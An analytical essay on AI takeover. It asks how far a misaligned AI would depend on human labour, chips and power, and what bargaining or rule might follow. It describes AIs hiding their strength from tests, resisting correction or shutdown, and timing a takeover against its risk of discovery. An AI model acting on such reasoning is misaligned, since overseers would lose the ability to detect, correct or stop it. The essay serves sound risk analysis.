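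Payment does depend on legitimacy of a different kind. A landlord takes the money because he expects banks to honour it and courts to enforce the lease. An AI that bought help would be relying on institutions that people already accept, and it could no longer buy help if it wrecked them. AISafety.info also cites Satoshi Nakamoto, who made billions anonymously by inventing Bitcoin. But Nakamoto has hardly touched that fortune, so the example is weak evidence that an unknown person could turn the money into factories.

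The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's AI systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, getting into real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut them down. Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously, in ways that resemble the rogue systems people fear.

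### Cats, emus and electric motors

In a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski mocked the idea that intelligence brings control. He argued that Stephen Hawking could not have got an unwilling cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats. He also cited Australia's attempt in 1932 to use soldiers with machine guns to kill the emus that were damaging farmers' wheat. The emus scattered and the campaign failed.

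The cat's owner fits the usual pattern of strong actors failing to get obedience, because the owner wants the cat alive, unhurt and inside the box. The emus are a more interesting case because the soldiers only wanted to kill them. But the army sent a handful of men with two guns and gave up within weeks. Killing emus took more people and patience than the army had supplied, and the government later got both by paying farmers a bounty for each bird. Farmers claimed about 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934.

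In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a substance that can solve any problem if there is enough of it. He argues that people gain knowledge by testing explanations against the world, and a test can take months however fast the tester thinks. He also says that people can choose not to build a malevolent, all-powerful computer that nobody can switch off. His point about testing is strong for medicine or chip-making but weaker for programming or fraud, where an AI could learn quickly from many attempts. His advice assumes that people would recognise such a computer in time.

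Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more historical argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish a system's capabilities from the power people give it. Factories took decades to get much benefit from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through important work too, with organisations demanding good performance on minor tasks before trusting a system with dangerous ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes a similar doubt among sceptics, who say even the most brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production.

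This is probably the best reason to expect AI to depend on people for a long time. It is a weaker reason to expect people to notice a problem in time to act, because a trial period would expose an incompetent system but not one that was waiting for a better opportunity. Organisations are also not always so careful. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler on the social network X. Within a week, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

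### RAND's four conditions

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and spread out. They then tried to disprove this by considering nuclear war, disease and climate change.

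The team judged that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team could not rule out extinction through engineered disease, or through the mass release of gases much more potent than carbon dioxide. Both would be immensely difficult and would have to be deliberate.

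The team concluded that an AI would fail unless it met four conditions:

- It has the aim of causing extinction.
- It controls the physical systems that create the threat.
- It can persuade people to help, and can hide its actions for long enough.
- It can carry on without people to support it.

The AI would therefore need people's help at first, but would eventually have to operate without them. After society collapsed, it would still have to kill the survivors, with nobody left to run the power stations. An AI that didn't mind being destroyed could do enormous harm without ever being able to operate independently. The Sociable, an online magazine, reports RAND's view that AI could cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to do so and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

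In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of such risks, objected that an AI could win without killing everyone. In May 1940, German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 percent of the Dutch population of 9 million, and the Netherlands surrendered. Once an AI had gained control in a similar way, the group argued, it could cause extinction by any method and take as long as it liked.

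The Observatory is right that taking control is easier than extinction, but the bombing of Rotterdam is an odd example for an AI that doesn't need people. German troops had already been fighting their way across the Netherlands for four days, and Germany was threatening to bomb Utrecht next. Dutch commanders also surrendered expecting most of their people to survive. Germany then had a population to rule, which required people's help.

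The Observatory also objected that RAND's researchers can't foresee everything a much more intelligent system might try. That is fair, but it makes the claim of danger hard to test, because nobody can refute it by showing that a particular plan would fail. The Observatory admits that its own scenario is speculative and that the disagreement depends largely on what people find plausible.

### Electricity, repairs, chips and robots

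An AI's dependence on people matters less the longer its equipment would keep working without their help and the sooner machines could be built to do their work. If the equipment lasts ten years and the machines take three to build, the AI could lose all human help and recover. It wouldn't need to own a chip factory at the start, as long as it could expect to have one before its chips wore out.

Electricity would probably be the most urgent problem. Coal-fired power stations usually keep at most a few months' fuel, gas-fired ones mostly rely on continuous pipeline deliveries, and nuclear reactors need refuelling every 18 to 24 months. Engineers also have to balance the grid constantly and repair lines after storms. But the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used only about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, so an AI could manage with far fewer power stations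 if nobody else was using them. Solar panels with batteries could run a small data centre for years with little attention. An electricity shortage would therefore be more likely to force an AI to run on less hardware than to shut it down completely.

A lack of repairs would take longer to harm an AI, but repairs are harder to automate. When Meta trained a large language model on 16,384 chips in 2024, unexpected problems, mostly with hardware, interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. If a tenth of an AI's working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, slightly less than half would still work after seven years. Robots could swap standard parts in a tidy data centre fairly easily, but they would find it much harder to reach a loose connector behind a cabinet in an old power station, where a human electrician works partly by touch.

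Making new chips is harder still. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. Each chip goes through thousands of steps that interact in ways engineers don't fully understand. According to *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, even a perfect analyst would have to keep making and testing real chips to find out why some were defective. The paper also suggests that AI able to match people and operate humanoid robots might raise the growth rate of chip production by only 20 to 30 percent over two or three years.

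Timothy B. Lee, Cotra's opponent in the debate, thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of the knowledge exists only in workers' heads. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge by then, because doing so is profitable, and that a very capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

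The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC offers some evidence for both of them. In 2023 it postponed production at its first advanced factory in Arizona, blamed a shortage of skilled workers, and brought in technicians from Taiwan. So the knowledge was hard to transfer even when the owner wanted to share it, but TSMC eventually got the factory working.

An AI could do without all these workers only if it had enough robots. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5* estimates which jobs robots would have to do in an economy that made only robots, chips and the things needed to produce them. Such an economy would have almost no use for waiters, doctors or lawyers. More than half of the tasks would be unnecessary or could be done without a body. Another 6 percent involve operating machines such as cranes, and 8 percent involve reading instruments or inspecting things. The remaining 33 percent require moving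 around and using hands. About half of this manual work takes place in factories, which designers can make predictable, and most of the rest is outdoors. Installation, maintenance and repair account for about 6 percent of all the labour.

Existing robot hands are poor. The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes that the human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors and that robots have nothing comparable. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5* replies that most work doesn't need hands that good, since people with simple hook prostheses farm, weld and work in construction. It guesses that even now, machines would fail at only a few percent of tasks if an AI as capable as a person directed them.

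Those few percent could still keep many people indispensable. Lee notes that if a robot can do 99 percent of a job at a mine in Chile, someone still has to be there to do the rest. He thinks all such jobs together would require far more than the few thousand workers Cotra suggests might be enough at a late stage. They also disagree about what is holding robots back. Cotra thinks it is mainly their intelligence, which is improving quickly. Lee stresses cost and reliability, and cites delivery robots that he saw working well on a university campus six years ago but that still aren't everywhere.

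### How long would it take?

Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI will become self-sufficient within ten years, meaning it could keep itself running and growing if every human died. Lee gives this less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 percent chance it never happens.

Robots could multiply quickly once they worked well, according to economic models. *The Industrial Explosion* argues that AI could first raise physical output tenfold within a few years by directing human workers, and that robot factories could then reproduce themselves about once a year. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, likewise calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. At that rate, 100,000 robots would become about 100 million in ten years. Converting car factories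 could make this much faster. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, look at how long factories take to build and how many components suppliers can make, because robots can't be copied like software.

These estimates are for a society that wants the robots, where companies order them, workers install them, and nobody attacks the factories. An AI in open conflict with humanity would probably take much longer to become independent than one that had people's cooperation. But if people were going to build the robots for profit anyway, the AI might only have to wait, and it might not even have to own them. RAND warned in a separate paper that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, although it thought proper use of existing security practices could reduce the danger.

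People might also do the physical work under an AI's direction. Lee thinks workers with cameras and earpieces could let an AI run a whole society a decade or more before robots could replace them affordably. He hopes they wouldn't accept this. Yet delivery riders in many cities already take instructions from an app, though they would be less willing to do so if they knew the work would help an AI take over.

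### Conquerors who needed allies

People often cite small forces' conquests of much larger societies to show that an AI could start with little and win. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The next year, the Aztecs drove his expedition out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of Spaniards. The survivors reached safety in Tlaxcala, a state at war with the Aztecs. When Cortés returned to besiege the capital in 1521, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of native allies, and smallpox had already killed many of the defenders.

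The Tlaxcalans helped Cortés because they wanted to destroy an enemy, not because they thought him their rightful ruler. But if they had turned him away in 1520, his expedition would probably have ended. If people are similarly divided when an AI looks for allies, some might help it against a rival government or company.

Francisco Pizarro had similar help in Peru, where a civil war had just divided the Inca empire and many subject peoples were glad to see it fall. He captured the emperor but could not reliably rule through the Inca hierarchy. Manco Inca, whom he had installed as a puppet, rebelled in 1536 and besieged the Spaniards in Cusco for months. They survived with the help of native allies, but an independent Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572.

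William of Normandy came closer to doing without the people who had helped him. After winning the Battle of Hastings in 1066 with perhaps 7,000 men, he claimed to be the lawful heir to the English throne and kept the existing system of counties, sheriffs and land tax. He also left several English earls in place. After a series of revolts, he gave almost all the great estates to his own followers. By 1086, only about two Englishmen still held large estates directly from him. He had needed the English nobility for just a few years, though he still needed English peasants.

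The famous conquests are also a biased sample. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with about 400 people and much the same weapons as Cortés had. He found neither a central government to capture nor a powerful ally. Hunger, disease, shipwreck and attacks destroyed the expedition, and only four of its members reached Mexico City, eight years later.

An AI's advantage over people might be much greater than the Spaniards' advantage over the Aztecs, but the AI would also need more from people than the Spaniards did. Cortés's men could get food from any village with a store of maize, whereas an AI would need advanced chips, which only a specialised industry can make. On the other hand, companies are already building data centres for AI and connecting it to their businesses, so it wouldn't start as an outsider in hostile territory, as the Spaniards did.

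### Needing people only for a while

If an AI needs people's cooperation to gain power but not once it has it, people have leverage at first and then lose it. To use that leverage, they have to recognise the danger in time and act together. An engineer who keeps a data centre running for a salary may not know that she is helping an AI take power. The AI would benefit from her belief that her employer and government are legitimate, and she wouldn't need to have any view about the AI's own right to rule.

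The number of people the AI needs also determines what kind of help it must get. While it needs tens of millions, most of the modern economy has to keep running, so an open war would be close to suicidal. If it needs only a few thousand, as Cotra points out, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough, and the AI would be more like Hume's tyrant with his guards. Cotra wants researchers to measure how many people AI needs and track how that changes.

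An AI that seized power while it still depended on human labour would have to rule for a time, even if it had no lasting interest in ruling. The German occupations of Western Europe suggest that, for four or five years, it could get a great deal of work out of people who hated it. Legitimacy might never become essential if the AI could replace human labour in that time, but if this took the fifty years that Lee expects, the AI would face the problems of a lasting government.

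Waiting is also risky for the AI, because people might discover its plans or build a rival. Carlsmith has stressed that many arguments for expecting AI takeover assume it would be very easy and possible in many ways. If success is uncertain, an AI also has to consider what it would lose by failing and what it could gain by behaving well.

Suppose an AI has a 30 percent chance of taking over now, but would have an 80 percent chance in five years if it remained undiscovered. If the risk of discovery is 10 percent a year, waiting gives it about a 47 percent chance, so it does better to wait. If the risk is 25 percent a year, waiting lowers its chance to about 19 percent, so it does better to act now, or to give up the attempt if failure would be bad enough for it. Better monitoring could therefore provoke an early attempt, but people would still be running the AI's power stations when it happened.

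## Once it no longer needed people, would it have reason to rule or bargain with them?

Suppose an AI no longer needs people because its robots mine the ore, make the chips and repair the power lines, and it doesn't care how people fare. It might still find them useful, as a farmer with good machines may still hire pickers at harvest, and then it could rule them or trade with them. If they weren't useful, it might leave them alone or take the resources they need to live. Recent models of this choice reach very different conclusions, mostly because their assumptions about the value of human work differ.

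### A bandit who settles down

The economist Henry Thompson, in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, argues that even a selfish and overwhelmingly strong AI would usually stop short of taking everything. He imagines an AI that wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which it can either buy from the people who own it or steal. Thompson begins with an AI that people can still punish, then removes their defences one at a time.

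In the first case, people can respond to a theft by taking the zinc back and imposing a penalty, such as limiting the AI's electricity. The AI gains more from theft than from trade if it gets away with it, but less if people punish it. People will punish it only if doing so leaves them better off than tolerating the theft. They may therefore let small thefts go, as most societies do with some crime, but a credible threat of punishment will make even a misaligned AI buy its zinc.

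In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals control the neighbouring areas and people can move some of their zinc production there. If the local AI takes everything, people leave and it gets little from them afterwards. If it takes only part, which Thompson calls skimming, they stay. Let S be what the AI gains by taking everything at once, T what it gains each year by skimming, and s what it gains each year after people have left, where S is the largest and s the smallest. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value it now puts on a unit of zinc that it will receive a year later. Skimming for ever is worth T/(1 − δ), and taking everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ), so the AI will skim if

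δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the right-hand side is 60/90, or two thirds. An AI that values next year's zinc at more than two thirds of this year's will restrain itself.

In the third case, people have nowhere to go because a single AI dominates. Thompson borrows from the economist Mancur Olson, who in 1993 compared roving bandits with settled ones. A roving bandit takes everything a village has, because anything he left would go to the next bandit. A bandit who settles down and keeps the others out does better by taking a regular share, since villagers who can keep part of the harvest will plant again. This gives him what Olson called an encompassing interest in the village. If he takes half of its output, he loses half a coin whenever the villagers produce a coin less. Thompson expects a dominant AI to tax people for the same reason. The formula stays the same,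 but s now stands for what the AI can take from people who have lost everything once and see little point in producing more.

A settled bandit who expects to die or lose power soon may still grab what he can. Thompson thinks an AI would be more patient, because it could back itself up and last indefinitely. He therefore warns that a proposal to make AIs safer by having them care only about the near future could backfire, since a powerful but short-sighted AI would have less reason to leave people anything. He applies the same reasoning to slavery, where a patient owner would feed, treat and educate its slaves as far as this raised their output. This is not much comfort, since American slave owners kept their slaves alive for a similar reason. Thompson accepts that people's lives get worse with each of his successive cases.

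In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. People can defend themselves by making only enough zinc for their own use, which leaves little to steal, and offering to make more if the AI pays in advance. Thompson takes this idea from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in late precolonial west central Africa, where villagers faced traders strong enough to rob them. The AI will pay if the delivery, discounted for the wait, is worth at least as much to it as spending its effort elsewhere. If a delivery would be worth 50 today and ignoring people is worth 40, the AI will pay as long as it values the later delivery at 80 percent or more of an immediate one. A less patient AI ignores people, who then live at subsistence level.

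This last case assumes that the AI can't threaten to kill people who refuse to make zinc. An AI this strong could surely make such threats, as conquerors often have, and refusing to produce would then protect people only if they could bear the punishment.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three things at once:

- People can't credibly punish the AI.
- They can't flee to a rival.
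- The AI is too impatient to care about what they would produce later.

### When people cost more than they produce

This assumes that the AI would rather have what people produce than the land, energy and materials they use. Thompson supports the assumption with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. An AI might be far better than people at making zinc but have an even larger advantage in designing tiny machines. Every hour it spent making zinc would be an hour not spent on design, so it would leave the zinc to people.

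Comparative advantage assumes that both sides keep what they own. It explains why trading with a neighbour is better than ignoring him, but not why trading is better than taking his land. Suppose a person makes 2 tonnes of zinc a year for the AI, and the AI's machines could make 3 tonnes with the land and energy that keep this person alive. The AI would gain a tonne a year by taking the land and energy.

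Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, mentions the replacement of horses and mules as a precedent. The United States had more than 25 million of them in 1920 and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and motor vehicles had taken over their work. Horses could still pull a plough as well as before, but for most farmers the work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

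This changes the role of patience in Thompson's formula. He takes s to be small because people who have lost everything produce little. If the AI's machines could use the land instead, s would be whatever the machines produced there. If that were 50 a year instead of 10, the AI would gain more by taking everything than by collecting its tax of 40, both immediately and in every later year. No amount of patience would stop it, and a patient AI would gain more from the theft than an impatient one because it would put more weight on the yearly difference between 50 and 40.

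Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI with no interest in what people own. It would have little reason to steal from people, but it might harm them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop. This follows the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that those who cause harm and those who suffer it can often reach a settlement themselves if bargaining is easy. But it is hard to see what people would pay with, since they would need something the AI wanted and could not easily take or make for itself.

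### How large a share could people insist on?

Aydin Mohseni asks whether people would be better off than they were before AI, which is a higher standard than escaping ruin. In Mohseni's model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. The result depends on these quantities:

- **x** is people's share. The AI gets the rest, 1 − x.
- **s** is how productive resources are in human hands, compared with 1 before AI. (This is a different s from Thompson's.)
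- **θ** is the AI's independence, meaning the fraction of its full productivity that it could keep without people's help. It runs from 0 to 1.
- **x̄** is the share people need if they are to keep up the work and institutions that help the AI.
- **γ** is the output the AI would lose if bargaining failed and people fought or sabotaged it, as a fraction of its full output.
- **x_h** is the share that would leave people exactly as well off as before AI.

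People's wellbeing is 1 − e^(−sx), so each additional bit of resources helps them less than the one before. Before AI they had all the resources and s was 1, which gives 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. To find x_h, we set the two equal:

1 − e^(−s·x_h) = 1 − e^(−1), so s·x_h = 1 and x_h = 1/s

If AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, people need only a quarter of them to live as well as before.

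Now take an AI that doesn't care about people, and suppose for the moment that they can't hurt it. If it gives them enough to keep working, it has 1 − x of the resources and uses them at full productivity. If it gives them nothing, it has all the resources but only a fraction θ of that productivity. It therefore gains from cooperation only if 1 − x is greater than θ, which means that people's share has to be less than 1 − θ. People do better than before only if their share is greater than x_h, and they can do the work only if it is at least x̄. Both sides can gain only if

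θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

With s = 4 and x̄ = 0.1, people need 25 percent to do as well as before and 10 percent to keep working, so the limit on θ is 0.75. If θ is 0.5, the AI would give up as much as 50 percent for their help, which leaves plenty of room for a deal. If θ is 0.8, it would give up at most 20 percent. It might still employ people for between 10 and 20 percent, but they would be worse off than before AI existed. If θ is above 0.9, it would not give up the 10 percent they need to keep working.

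The AI's capability, meaning its output per unit of resources, does not appear in this condition. An AI that becomes a thousand times as productive gains a thousand times as much from people's help, but it can also produce a thousand times as much without them. People's gains from exchange depend on how far the AI can do without them.

People may also have leverage if they can do damage. The AI will then accept a somewhat larger human share to avoid a fight, up to 1 − θ + γ, where γ is the fraction of its output that people could destroy. For a fully independent AI (θ = 1), the limit is γ. In the example, people would need to be able to destroy more than a quarter of the AI's output to live as well as they did before.

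| Independence θ | Damage γ | Most the AI would give people | Could people reach the 25% they need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0 | 20% | No |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 30% | Yes |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10% | No |
| 1 | 0.3 | 30% | Yes |

In the third and fifth rows, the AI would be better off if people did not exist and makes concessions to them to keep the peace. Mohseni does not count this as a relationship that benefits both sides. The arrangement could also be temporary, because γ is a fraction. Sabotage that destroys 30 units of output is a serious threat to an AI that produces 100, but once the AI produces 1,000, the same sabotage destroys only 3 percent of its output. The calculation also assumes that people would carry out their threat. As Thompson's first case shows, they might not if fighting would leave them worse off than giving in.

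In both models, a selfish AI treats people well only while they have something to offer or can harm it. Thompson's dominant AI taxes people but leaves them enough to stay productive. When Mohseni's AI still needs people and holds nearly all the bargaining power, it similarly leaves them little more than x̄ if the alternative would be worse for them.

Thompson and Mohseni disagree about whether human work will remain worth more than the resources people use. Thompson assumes it will, while Mohseni assumes that AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable, until human work is no longer worth more than those resources. Neither assumption is a result of the models. I think Thompson's is reasonable for a long transition but doubtful as a permanent one, because a better AI could get more and more out of an acre of land, while a person needs some minimum amount of land to live on.

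They also use different standards. If a tax left people with half of what they used to have, Thompson could correctly say that they had avoided catastrophe, and Mohseni could correctly say that AI had made them worse off.

Competition between AIs also helps people less in Mohseni's model. Rival AIs may bid against each other for human workers, but none will pay more than the workers' help is worth, so people's share can't rise above 1 − θ. If an AI can buy the same input from any of several groups of people, the groups will undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. To keep their leverage, people would have to control an input the AI couldn't get elsewhere, or agree to sell their inputs jointly.

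### Accepting a bad deal

An agreement can leave people worse off than before, even if they were free to reject it. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed, and a strong opponent can make that outcome much worse for the weaker side than what it had before the two met.

In Mohseni's model, people can end up worse off than before AI even if the AI depends on them completely. Suppose that s is still 4 and x̄ is still 0.1, and that a breakdown in relations would halve people's wellbeing from its pre-AI level of 0.63 to about 0.32. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power could offer them 10 percent of the resources, which would give them a wellbeing of about 0.33, and they would accept because this is slightly better than a breakdown. People who bargained well would get more. The AI's bargaining power here stands for advantages such as patience, speed and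 the ability to commit itself, and an AI that needed people might not have all of these at first.

The Choctaw accepted a deal of this kind in 1830. Under heavy pressure from American officials, their leaders signed a treaty giving up about 11 million acres in Mississippi in return for land farther west. The officials had told them that if they stayed, they would have to live under Mississippi law and could expect no federal protection. No war followed, and the leaders who signed presumably thought refusing would be worse. But the Choctaw lost their country, and many died on the journey west.

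The treaty gave the United States the land whether or not the Choctaw thought the country had a right to it. Bargaining power differs from legitimacy because it comes from what each side can offer, withhold or damage.

Beliefs about legitimacy could still affect a bargain indirectly. If people thought an AI was entitled to rule, they might work for a smaller share and be less inclined to sabotage it. If they thought its offer was outrageous, they might refuse it even if refusing left them worse off. In experiments where one person proposes how to split some money and another can only accept or reject the split, many people reject offers of less than about 20 percent, even though both then get nothing. This willingness to refuse could win people a larger share while the AI needed their work, but it would not matter to an AI that could work just as well without them and had nothing to fear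 from them.

### Rights and contracts

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that people should give advanced AIs legal rights so that trade becomes more attractive than war. They think current law makes conflict likely because it treats AIs as property. If a company owns an AI that shares 40 percent of its goals and could replace it with one that shares 80 percent, the company will want to switch off or retrain the first. The AI will expect this and try to prevent it. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off at peace but each does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

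The legal penalties that deter people would do little to deter an AI that already expects its owner to switch it off, because it has little more to lose. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be switched off would help much by itself. It would benefit AIs at people's expense, so AIs would expect people to withdraw it once it became a burden.

They propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. They explain the value of contracts with the example of a sale. If the buyer pays and the seller delivers, each gets 3. If neither does, each gets 1. If one performs and the other cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets 0. Without a court, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so no sale takes place. If a court makes the cheat pay damages, both end up with 2, so both prefer to perform and get 3.

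A court couldn't enforce an AI's promise not to destroy humanity, because nobody would be left to sue, but it could enforce billions of smaller contracts. For example, an AI might supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing power to use for its own goals. Salib and Goldstein argue that both sides would expect to gain so much from continued trade that neither would want to end it by attacking.

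This scheme is meant for moderately powerful AIs, which have some chance of escaping human control but would run a serious risk in an open conflict. Salib and Goldstein exclude AIs that could reliably overpower humanity, because such systems "may simply not need anything from humans". They add that comparative advantage could keep people valuable to AIs long after AIs surpass them, so even some superintelligent systems might belong in the moderate group. Thompson and Mohseni disagree about whether people would remain valuable in this way.

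Mohseni points out that an AI that needed nothing would gain nothing from trade with people, so it would lose its reason to honour the contracts. Laws could still protect people if something enforced them against the AI. But the enforcer would have to be either another AI, which might not care about people either, or a restraint inside the first AI, which would be a form of alignment.

### Why bargaining might fail

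Two sides may fail to agree even when both have something to lose. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the political scientist James Fearon's theory of war to AIs with roughly human abilities. Fearon starts from the premise that war is destructive, so there is usually some peaceful division that both sides would prefer to fighting.

Suppose an AI and people are contesting 100 units of resources, the AI has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting. The AI can expect 50 units from a war and people can expect 30. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful division that gives the AI between 50 and 70.

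They could miss this range if they disagreed about who would win. If people thought the AI had only a 30 percent chance of winning, they would expect 60 from a war and offer the AI no more than 40, which it would reject. Goldstein thinks such errors are especially likely with AI, because its abilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought a war like this.

An AI might also hide its strength. Mohseni considers a case where people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If hiding had few enough drawbacks and was likely enough to work, both aligned and misaligned AIs would pretend to be weaker than they were. Tests would then miss the AIs that people most needed to know about, and catching an AI pretending would not show that it was hostile.

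A second problem is that the balance of power may be changing. Suppose the AI's chance of winning will rise from 60 to 95 percent within five years. It could then expect 85 from a war, so people could hope to keep at most 15. They might prefer to fight now, when they can expect 30. The AI might sincerely offer to let them keep 40 for ever, which would be better for both sides than fighting now, but people would have little reason to believe it would keep its word once it was stronger. Goldstein suggests limiting how quickly AI abilities can grow. Mohseni recommends finding ways to bind AIs to future terms while people can still halt their development, because any later terms will reflect the AIs' greater strength.

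Goldstein's other concern is that humans and AIs might be unable to limit a war between them. Human enemies have sometimes spared each other's cities or stopped at a river, because both sides had cities and could recognise the river as a boundary. An AI might have no cities, civilians or territory, so it is less clear what the two sides could agree to spare. He suggests that giving AIs some territory might help.

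He doesn't extend this analysis to an AI vastly stronger than humanity, a case he compares to people stepping on anthills. In the example, if the AI were certain to win and would lose nothing in the war, it could expect to get all 100 units by fighting, so it would accept only a division that gave it everything. Under the theory, this would still be a bargain if it spared people the losses of fighting.

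### Would it leave people alone?

An AI that had no reason to bargain with people might also have no reason to attack them. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) recommends legal rights for AIs on much the same grounds as Salib and Goldstein. In the discussion that followed, Barnett argued that as people lost influence, harming them would become easier for AIs but also less important. He compared people's future position to that of hunter-gatherers today, who almost never get in anyone else's way, so few people have a reason to act against them. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them.

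This is a good argument against the idea that an AI would kill people because it saw them as rivals, but it is less convincing about land. Hunter-gatherers once lived across most of the habitable world and lost nearly all of it, in many places to farmers who wanted the soil. Those who remain live mainly in deserts, forests and the Arctic, where until recently few outsiders wanted to settle.

Barnett anticipates a version of this objection, which is that people kill many wild animals by clearing forests, without having anything against the animals. He thinks AIs would treat people better than that, partly because people can negotiate and make agreements, and partly because people might enhance their own abilities to keep up. He also suggests that AIs might develop a norm against harming weaker agents, since each AI could one day be weaker than its successors. Being able to negotiate does give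 people an advantage over animals, but the Choctaw could negotiate too and were still forced off their land.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Barnett that a negotiated solution might amount to extortion. AIs that didn't care about people could agree among themselves to threaten a war and demand payment for calling it off. As the war became less risky for them, they could demand more, until all they offered people was a painless death in return for not resisting. Byrnes also thinks that human norms are stable because most people want to do what those around them approve of, and that we shouldn't expect AIs to share this desire.

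Barnett answered that even extortion probably wouldn't leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, because AIs would create so much new wealth. He thought people could still have a comfortable retirement. That is possible, but the size of the economy doesn't determine who gets the wealth, and an AI that didn't need or fear people would have no selfish reason to share it.

Mohseni agrees with Barnett that people would lose nothing from failed bargaining with an AI that could get all it wants without touching what they have. But an AI could make people worse off without starting a war, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials until they couldn't afford enough to live on.

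Whether an AI that no longer needed people would have reason to rule or bargain with them depends on what it wants and how much of that people use. Humanity's energy use equals about 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so an AI could leave people all the energy they use now and give up very little. It would have to give up a larger share of the land, because farms cover more than a third of the world's land surface, though better technology could reduce that a great deal.

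If the AI did want those resources, it would have to care about people to leave them enough. Mohseni measures this by the weight the AI gives to human wellbeing, where 0 means that it cares only about its own goal and 1 means that it cares only about people. For a fully independent AI with all the bargaining power and nothing to fear from people, the weight has to be greater than

κ/(κ + s/e)

where κ is the AI's output per unit of resources and e is about 2.72. With s = 4, the required weight is 0.40 if κ is 1 and about 0.99 if κ is 100. The better the AI is at turning resources into what it wants, the more it gives up by leaving some to people, and the more it has to care about them to do so. But if people also become a hundred times as productive, so that s is 400, they need only a quarter of one percent of the resources, and the required weight is 0.40 again.

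The exact numbers mean little because they depend on the units used to measure the AI's success and people's wellbeing, but the pattern is more informative. An AI has to be almost perfectly aligned only if its use for resources keeps growing faster than people's need for them shrinks. Mohseni calls this condition the premise of insatiable goals and accepts that it could be false. Mohseni adds that even if an AI did care enough, less caring systems that kept more for themselves might spread faster unless someone held them back.

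An AI with modest goals could easily keep people comfortable. But people might also want to be able to correct the AI when they object to what it does. Mohseni shows that if people value this enough, they can be worse off than before AI even when it provides them with plenty. An AI that cares about its own goal has a reason to resist correction, and the more likely people are to correct it, the more it has to care about them to let them.

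## Does a human faction with powerful AI escape the need for legitimacy?

A president who used AI to cancel the next election would still want people to govern. Most of a faction's other likely aims also depend on compliance. To stamp out a religion, for example, a ruler has to make millions of people stop practising it, year after year, in their own homes. Compared with an AI that only wants land and electricity, a human faction is therefore usually closer to the end of Sullivan's scale where strong states do badly.

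Recognition is even harder to take by force, because someone else has to grant it. The Taliban captured Kabul in August 2021, but more fighters would not have helped them gain recognition or the Afghan central bank's reserves in the United States. The US refused to hand over those reserves, about $7 billion, and no country formally recognised the new government until Russia did in July 2025.

Some factions want things that require no obedience. Israel wanted to deny Iraq a nuclear reactor, and in 1981 its aircraft wrecked the one at Osirak in a single raid. A government that feared a rival's AI might bomb its data centres for a similar reason. A faction could also want land, as settlers did, or want a minority gone. In 1972, Idi Amin gave most of Uganda's Asians ninety days to leave, and nearly all of them did. The economy suffered badly because they had run much of the country's trade. A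 ruler whose machines could run the shops and factories could expel people without doing that damage.

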